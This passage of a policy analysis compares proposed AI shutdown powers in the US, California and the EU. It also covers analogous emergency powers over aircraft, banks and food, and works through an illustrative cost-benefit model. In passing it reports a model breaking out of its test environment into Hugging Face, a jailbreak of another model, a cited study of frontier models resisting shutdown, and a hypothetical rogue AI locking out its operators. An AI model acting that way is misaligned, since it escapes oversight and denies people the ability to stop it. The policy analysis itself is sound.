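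Officials might also learn of an incident late, because a company has 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it.

### Whether the two incidents would qualify

The events behind the June order would probably not have met the trigger. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and a model that does what a user has tricked it into doing isn't concealing anything or resisting a shutdown. No deaths or large losses were reported. The government could argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, but the researchers' work looks like the kind of testing the bill excludes. If criminals or spies had used the same jailbreak, the exclusion would not have applied, but the government would still have had to show that one of the four incidents had occurred.

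The sponsors' announcement says the bill addresses the problems behind both incidents and any future model with "insufficient guardrails", but weak safeguards are not among the bill's triggers.

It is less clear whether the exclusion covers the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted outside its test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the exclusion ended when the model got out. OpenAI could reply that the bill does not define "other structured testing" and that the model was still taking part in a test. If the model broke into Hugging Face to complete its assigned task, OpenAI could also argue that it intended the goal but not the method. In DW's view, the proposed mechanism would not stop a product in testing, such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

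The timing may explain the poor fit. The bill's text is marked as drafted on 13 July, while DW described the break-in as "this week's incident" in its coverage of the proposal. The sponsors had apparently settled the wording before they knew about the break-in, which became the best argument for the bill. They could fix the exclusion by limiting it to what a model does inside the test environment.

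### Appeals, penalties and missing limits

A company that receives an order must act "as soon as practicable". It must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the technical records of its operation), tell users how the order affects them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. Preserving the weights keeps the evidence and lets the company restart the model later.

To see how an appeal would work, suppose the Secretary of Homeland Security had issued the June order under this bill, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June.

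| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 5:21 p.m. on Sunday 14 June |
| Secretary decides, if the company asked at the last moment | Friday 19 June |
| Company asks the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order | Tuesday 11 August |
| Court rules | None |

The model would stay offline while the request is pending, because asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order. A company would have one weekend to prepare its case, and the bill does not require the Secretary to show it the evidence. If the Secretary has not answered after five days, the request would count as refused. This deadline would prevent the department from leaving the request undecided for months, which the export rules would have allowed in Anthropic's case.

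The bill's biggest improvement on the June order is court review. Unlike the export control statute, the bill contains no exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, so judges could presumably review whether the Secretary's decision was reasonable and supported by evidence. An appeals court can also normally suspend an agency's order while it considers the case. But the bill gives only the company the right to go to court, so Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over Fable 5, would need another legal route.

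An order under the bill would last until the Secretary or a court lifted it, whereas India limits each internet shutdown order to 15 days. The bill also doesn't specify what a company has to show to bring its model back online. In June, Anthropic made four broad commitments while its model was offline, and a company under an open-ended order would have as much reason to agree to such requests.

The Secretary must report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline and doesn't require publication. The company must notify users of the order where practicable, but the reasons might stay hidden because non-public information that a company submits is exempt from freedom of information laws. That exemption makes sense for details of a security flaw, but a published summary of the reasons would reveal much less and would let outsiders compare orders.

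Disobeying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and breaking the bill's other rules up to $2 million a day. The $20 million maximum is about 15 times the daily AI revenue of a company that just meets the $500 million threshold, but only about 15 per cent for a company with AI revenue of $50 billion a year. The larger company might still profit from keeping a popular model online. The department can impose a penalty only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. In an urgent case, the Attorney General could ask a district court to force the company to comply.

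An exception for technical defects could undermine all this. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a late report, but a company that received an emergency order and found that its switch didn't work could apparently take up to 30 days to repair it without a penalty. Excluding emergency orders from the exception would close this gap, and regular drills would make it less likely to matter.

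### A switch held by the company

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a narrower measure in September. His AI Emergency Button Act would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but the developer, not the government, would decide when to use it. Kennedy argued that a self-improving model could, in the worst case, escape effective human control.

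On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can stop. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a further delay.

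Paul's objection is strongest against a law that doesn't define "advanced" carefully. The House bill's cost and revenue thresholds would exempt most makers of medical software, though they might still cover a large company that builds a frontier model into a hospital product. The failed request shows little about how many senators support the idea, because the Senate never voted on it.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, listed two other proposals before the Senate that month: a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence and a safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley. Stanciuc reported that senators expected neither these proposals nor Kennedy's bill to advance.

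Senate negotiators were also working on a broader draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Blocking a model before release would avoid much of the disruption of a shutdown, since nobody would depend on the model yet. The draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including any that California passes on emergency shutdown.

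### California's proposal

California considered a shutdown requirement two years before Congress did. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required frontier developers to implement shutdown capabilities and write safety protocols before training a model. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would also have prohibited the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers. From 2026, developers would have needed an independent audit every year, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex.

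Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He acknowledged the risks but wanted regulation to be based on evidence. He also objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder law that relies mainly on transparency and incident reports.

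Newsom's September 2026 order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, as LAist pointed out in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on several changes to the law, including a "kill switch" for frontier models that independent experts would check continually.

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on it as outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, summarizes the report's main recommendations. Companies would need verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the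 use of AI to design more powerful AI. This limit on development goes well beyond switching off a deployed model.

The report reserves the state's power for an imminent threat that the developer cannot or will not contain. It provides for several levels of intervention, and an order would take effect immediately, before court review. The condition about the developer is sensible because a company that is already shutting down its own model doesn't need an order. The House bill has no such condition. The report leaves open how long officials must wait before they treat a slow response as a refusal, and in a fast-moving cyberattack, an hour might be too long.

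These conditions give clearer answers than the federal bill in the summer's two incidents. OpenAI was presumably willing and able to stop its test once it discovered the break-in at Hugging Face, so the state would have had no reason to step in. In June, Dario Amodei reportedly resisted a request to withdraw Fable 5, which could count as a refusal. The dispute would then have been about whether the threat was imminent. Anthropic's finding that other public models could do the same things would have been directly relevant to that question, while its bearing on export law was unclear.

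The recommendations on reporting and testing would also make an emergency order more likely to work. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the current 15 days, and that developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut those systems down. The federal bill has neither requirement.

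Independent checks depend on inspectors who are willing to fail a company. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want to keep working with those companies. To reduce this pressure, the report recommends that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself. Newsom's order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 just to publish the criteria and application procedures for such organizations.

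A California shutdown order could have effects far outside the state. According to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, and a company told to shut down a hosted model might well withdraw it everywhere. The AI Kill Switch Act does not override state shutdown powers, so a model could be subject to both federal and California orders. If only one government lifted its order, the company still could not fully restore service.

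The recommendations are not yet a bill. State legislators can propose new bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic welcomed the report's contribution on issues such as independent evaluation.

### The power the European Union already has

Frontier AI laws usually rely on less drastic measures than a shutdown. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with rules in other countries, found that they repeatedly call for safety frameworks, transparency and risk assessments. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes such requirements but also lets regulators take a model off the market.

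Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model comply with its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The act scheduled the Commission's enforcement powers over these models to begin on 2 August 2026. Although Article 93 calls these measures requests, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

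The Commission may withdraw a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", a looser standard than either American proposal uses, but the procedure is more careful. The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make legally binding any commitments the provider offers. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts, but can skip this step in urgent cases. EU courts can review the result. These steps suit a model with a persistent flaw better than an AI agent that is already breaking into computers.

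A withdrawal under the act applies only to the EU market. A provider could try to comply by blocking connections from Europe, which is easier than checking every user's nationality, the step the June order would have required. Europeans could bypass the block with a VPN.

### The measures compared

The table shows where each measure stood in early December 2026. The two federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first, though their sponsors could reintroduce them.

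| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Publication | Review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | None | Notice to users and a report to Congress; no duty to publish | Reconsideration by the Secretary, then a federal appeals court | Introduced in the House, 23 July 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Developer's judgement | Developer | No government order | No government order | No government order | Fast-track request blocked in the Senate, 16 September 2026 |
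| California's 2026 report | Imminent threat that the developer cannot or will not contain | State officials | No bill text yet | No bill text yet | Court, after the order takes effect | Recommendation |
| SB 1047 (California) | Required a shutdown capability | Developer | No emergency order | No emergency order | No emergency order | Vetoed in 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | None | Reasons go to the provider | Provider normally heard first; EU courts | Law since 2024 |

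## Who should hold an AI shutdown power, and under what checks

The proposed laws would give the power to shut down an AI model to different parties, including a cabinet secretary, state officials and the developer. The record of internet shutdowns and disabled cars can help lawmakers choose among them only if an AI emergency would be similar enough to those cases.

### How far the comparison holds

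Trackers of internet shutdowns record the times officials cut a connection, but not the times they considered it and decided not to. Nobody can therefore calculate how often holders of the power misuse it, or use the trackers to predict how often an AI shutdown power would go wrong. The trackers are more useful for studying what happens after a cut, such as whether a court ruled in time or how many bystanders lost service, because those answers don't depend on how many other cuts officials rejected. There is also some evidence of restraint, since Kerala reported no shutdowns under the same national rules that Jammu and Kashmir used 93 times.

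Many of the cases also come from authoritarian states. Myanmar had the most shutdowns in 2025, and its generals' behavior is weak evidence of how American or European officials would act. But review is slow in democracies as well. India's Supreme Court ruled on the Kashmir shutdown after 159 days, and the US Commerce Department lifted its order against Anthropic before a court could rule on a customer's lawsuit. Democracies may use such powers less often, but their courts have not reliably ruled fast enough to help the people affected.

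A more important difference is that an internet shutdown tries to prevent harm by stopping everyone in a place from communicating, while an AI shutdown may stop the thing causing the harm. If an AI agent is breaking into hospital computers, stopping the model could end the attack, much as slowing a stolen car ends a police chase. The failure of internet shutdowns to calm protests is almost irrelevant to such a case.

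The comparison with internet shutdowns is closer when people are misusing a model, because they can switch to another one, as the scam centres in Myanmar switched to satellite internet. Shutting down a model also takes away a tool that other people use to write, translate and look things up, so it can restrict expression even if officials don't intend it to.

An AI emergency may also leave no time for a court, since no judge could hold a hearing during an attack that unfolds in minutes. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece by lawyers and technologists, describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed its servers' passwords to lock out the people in charge. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* cites a Berkeley study in which seven frontier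 models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.5, worked to avoid being shut down.

But the judge can rule after the shutdown starts. California lets officials cut mobile service in an emergency and apply for a court order within hours. The same rule could work for AI, because most of the harm from a mistaken shutdown builds up over days and weeks. Some emergencies will also be slower than the one in the opinion piece. The June order, for example, followed a researchers' report, with no public sign of an attack.

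### Emergency powers over aircraft, banks and food

In several industries, American officials already have emergency powers similar to an AI shutdown power. They can stop a company's product or service because it has become dangerous.

| | Aircraft | Banks | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The authority that licensed the bank | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
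| Evidence needed | The FAA's judgement that a safety emergency requires immediate action | Grounds listed in law, such as insolvency | A reasonable probability that the food is unsafe and will cause serious illness or death |
| Speed | One day in January 2024 | One day for Silicon Valley Bank | Days, because the company can first recall the food itself |
| Later review | Federal appeals court; a separate safety board for suspended certificates | For national banks, a federal court if the bank sues within 30 days | FDA hearing within two days of the order |

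The FAA's record includes a serious failure to act. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA required updated instructions for pilots but let the plane keep flying. That December, the FAA estimated that a flaw in the plane could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if it wasn't fixed. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March. Shutdown trackers have no equivalent case of a switch holder waiting too long. The 737 MAX case also shows the value of having more than one holder, since China's regulator didn't have to wait for the FAA.

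The FAA acted faster in January 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 on a Friday evening. The next day, the agency grounded the 171 planes with the same kind of panel and left other 737s in service. On 24 January it approved an inspection procedure, and each plane could fly again once it had passed the inspection. The airlines therefore knew what they had to do, whereas in June 2026 Anthropic had to negotiate the terms for its models' return.

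Aviation law also provides a quick outside check. If the FAA suspends an airline's certificate, citing an emergency, the airline has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, to review whether an emergency exists. The board has five days to answer. If it finds no emergency, it puts the suspension on hold during the appeal. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same two deadlines, but the request goes back to the official who issued the order. Sending the request to an independent board instead would take no longer.

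Bank regulators can close a bank without cutting off its customers for long. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion. California's regulator closed the bank the next day and handed it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Depositors could access all their money the following Monday, because the government had decided to protect even deposits above the insurance limit. An AI company could similarly prepare for a shutdown by keeping an older model ready to take over.

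The FDA normally has to give a company the chance to recall unsafe food voluntarily before ordering a recall. Congress gave the FDA the power to order food recalls in 2011, and the agency first had to use it on an uncooperative company in 2018, over herbal products that could contain salmonella. Companies probably cooperate partly because they know an order could follow. California's proposed AI shutdown power would similarly apply only if the developer cannot or will not contain the threat.

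All these agencies have an established way to measure the hazard, which an AI regulator would lack. A laboratory can confirm salmonella, and an accountant can find that a bank is insolvent. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that there is no accepted way to measure a model's potential for loss of control. An AI regulator might therefore have to act on weaker evidence, which makes prompt outside review more important.

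### Who could hold the power

Senator Kennedy's bill would leave the decision to the developer alone, which knows its model best and can stop it without waiting for an order. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI told 31 members of Congress in September 2026 that its staff have 30 minutes to check whether an alert is genuine. OpenAI also said it was working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. That would be faster, but if real emergencies are rare, most automatic shutdowns could be false alarms, as with the proposed drunk-driving sensors in cars.

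The main danger, as Vermeer of RAND warned, is that the developer won't use its switch. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that private companies should not decide by themselves how to deploy models with national security capabilities. Even so, a developer should always be free to stop its own model, because requiring permission would only delay the shutdown.

**An executive agency.** Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act want the government to be able to act when a company doesn't. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who wants to ensure that humans "remain the ones who can say stop", and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who expects such control to help the industry grow because "brakes are the reason cars go fast". An agency can use secret intelligence and coordinate several companies at once. But unlike a driver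 using the brakes, the company would not be the one deciding when to stop.

The danger is that officials will use the power for political ends or on poor evidence. Rozenshtein described the June order as a "standardless export letter" and argued that Congress should set standards and define a process. Courts can correct an abuse, but often late. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) noted in September, months after the dispute began, that a court had struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic.

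Limits on formal orders may also lead officials to rely on informal pressure. Before the June order, the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, although Transformer found that the White House had no specific authority to block a model's deployment. In *Locked Down*, Leicht warns that an agency that sees models before release can delay them simply by testing them for longer. A shutdown law could reduce this problem by requiring officials to record and report informal requests.

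**A court acting within hours.** The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a one-day court procedure for government takeovers of large failing financial companies. If the company objects, the Treasury Secretary must ask a federal court in Washington for approval. The court has 24 hours to decide, and the government wins automatically if the court misses the deadline. Regulators have apparently never used this procedure, so it shows only that Congress thought a one-day hearing was feasible.

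A judge with one day to decide and little technical knowledge may accept the government's account, especially if the evidence is secret. Technical advisers with security clearances could help. An AI law could also reverse the default, so that an order lapses unless the court confirms it in time.

Requiring two parties to approve a shutdown would guard against one mistaken, corrupt or hacked official, but it would also block some justified shutdowns. Suppose each party would approve one bad order in ten and nine good orders in ten. If they judge independently, both would approve only 1 per cent of bad orders, but also only 81 per cent of good ones. In practice they would probably rely on the same report from the same company, so they would often make the same mistake.

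Requiring two parties to agree makes more sense for keeping a model offline than for stopping it in the first hour. One party could order a short shutdown, which would end unless the other agreed to extend it. This would also settle in advance who can restore service.

**An independent regulator.** Two days before the June order, Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a regulator modelled on the FAA. Qualified third parties would test every model above a certain level of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, but only over those risks and with safeguards against political favouritism.

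Anthropic, which Amodei runs, can afford the tests more easily than a start-up can, and Axios expected critics to accuse it of trying to lock in its dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). But the proposal would also let the government block Anthropic's own models.

OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 is weaker. It would require the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate models before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead with one if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. CAISI would also develop its methods with the companies it tests, which could give those companies too much influence. Since there are only about five frontier developers, Khan suggests that the government could run the assessments itself.

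Leicht prefers to spread power among civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators. He worries that once the important information is classified, intelligence agencies will argue that only they can judge the risks. He points to the NTSB as a model for investigating incidents, because it can demand evidence but doesn't regulate the industry.

No single holder avoids all these problems, but dividing the power according to how long a shutdown lasts would reduce them. The developer could stop its model at any moment. If the developer failed to contain a serious threat, an agency could order a short shutdown, and a court or independent board would have to approve anything longer. Officials would still sometimes shut down a model by mistake, but the approval requirement would limit how long the mistake could last.

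### Whether the switch is a target

Critics argue that any mandatory kill switch gives attackers something to exploit. CyberScoop points out that researchers found a serious flaw in the Clipper Chip's government access system in 1994, a year after the chip was developed. The article acknowledges that the Clipper Chip threatened the secrecy of messages, whereas an AI kill switch threatens the availability of a service. Losing the service could still be serious if banks, power grids and water systems come to depend on AI agents.

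The comparison is strongest for a switch that the government can operate directly. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would instead order the company to stop the model. Companies can already do this, as Anthropic showed in June, so the law would not necessarily create a new way into their systems. But it would create a new risk of forged orders, so companies would need a reliable way to verify each order. They could also require two employees to approve a shutdown, a precaution that might have limited the damage at Texas Auto Center.

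CyberScoop also warns that foreign governments may avoid American AI if the U.S. government can shut it down. The June order has already given them reason to worry about this. A law with clear limits might reassure them more than no law, though it would not remove the risk.

### Control built into chips

HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a proposal to give each chip a digital licence that a regulator would have to renew periodically, similar to Nitzberg's idea of chips that stop working without a regular message from the authorities. This could affect open-weight models, which Lieu says the AI Kill Switch Act as written would not cover (quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu).

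But disabling a chip may also interrupt work unrelated to the AI being shut down. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars among the uses of its graphics processors. A licence limited to data-centre chips would spare some of these uses, but not the many unrelated customers who share a data centre. Hackers or repressive governments could also misuse the switch, as HotHardware notes. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the question, because even the suspicion of a backdoor can cost it sales. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, China's internet regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the company's H20 chips, and NVIDIA denied that one exists.

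Congress is close to passing a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smuggling by verifying where advanced chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft would allow verification through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The industry's trade group called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster said NVIDIA's staff had privately told him they could do it.

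CyberScoop wrongly describes this bill as mandating a kill switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause stating that the bill may not be construed as requiring one. The group, which supports the bill, overstates the clause when it says the bill forbids kill switches. A manufacturer could apparently still add one, and a later law could require it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and other chip measures to the annual defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed. Days before Scott's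 endorsement, NVIDIA had announced that it would require some foreign customers to use its own tracking software.

### A worked example with invented figures

Whether a shutdown power does more good than harm depends on how often officials use it well, how often someone misuses it, and how much damage each use prevents or causes. All the figures in this example are invented to illustrate how the safeguards affect the result, and are not estimates of the real risks.

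Suppose each year there is a 2 per cent chance of an AI incident that would cause $50 billion in damage. Officials act in time in half of these incidents, and a timely shutdown prevents 40 per cent of the damage. The expected benefit is 0.02 × $50 billion × 0.5 × 0.4, or $200 million a year. The expected harm comes from three kinds of wrongful shutdown.

| Wrongful use | Chance per year | Length | Cost per day | Expected harm per year |
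|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken order | 10% | 30 days | $40 million | $120 million |
| Abusive order | 5% | 90 days | $40 million | $180 million |
| Hacked switch | 2% | 5 days | $400 million | $40 million |

The hacked switch costs more per day because the attacker takes down several companies' models at once. The power's total harm is $340 million a year, which is $140 million more than its benefit.

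Suppose that every order expires after seven days unless a judge renews it, and that the judge renews every justified order and no others. Alternatively, suppose that officials must first try a narrower step, such as disabling one function, which costs a tenth as much per day as a full shutdown. In wrongful cases, they never go beyond that step. But in a real emergency, the delay means they prevent 30 per cent of the damage instead of 40 per cent.

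| Rule | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net result per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | $200 million | $340 million | −$140 million |
| Seven-day expiry date | $200 million | $82 million | +$118 million |
| Narrower step first | $150 million | $70 million | +$80 million |
| Both | $150 million | $44 million | +$106 million |

Either safeguard makes the power worth having, but using both gives a slightly worse result than the expiry date alone. The expiry date already keeps wrongful orders short, so trying a narrower step first saves less than the delay costs in real emergencies. If officials could skip the narrower step when they had good evidence that it would fail, and did so only in real emergencies, the benefit would return to $200 million and the net result would rise to $156 million. A graduated response should therefore be the normal procedure, with a reviewable exception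 for urgent cases.

The expiry date depends heavily on the judge, because it might achieve nothing if officials could renew their own orders, as they can in India. Neither safeguard helps against the hacker, who ignores the narrower step and finishes within seven days. With both safeguards in place, hacking causes $40 million of the remaining $44 million in harm, so the critics' concern about security becomes the most important one.

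The result also depends on how likely a major incident is and how much damage it would do, which nobody knows. If the chance were 0.2 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent, the benefit would be at most $20 million and the power would do more harm than good under every rule in the table. If the damage were $500 billion instead of $50 billion, the power would be worth having even without safeguards, and a rigid requirement to try a narrower step first would do more harm than good. People who disagree about shutdown powers may therefore mainly disagree about how likely and severe an AI disaster is.

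The rate of abuse is just as uncertain, because one disputed American order is too little evidence to estimate it. Other inputs are easier to learn. Companies could use past outages to estimate what a day offline costs their customers, and regular drills would show whether the switch works and how quickly they can stop a model.
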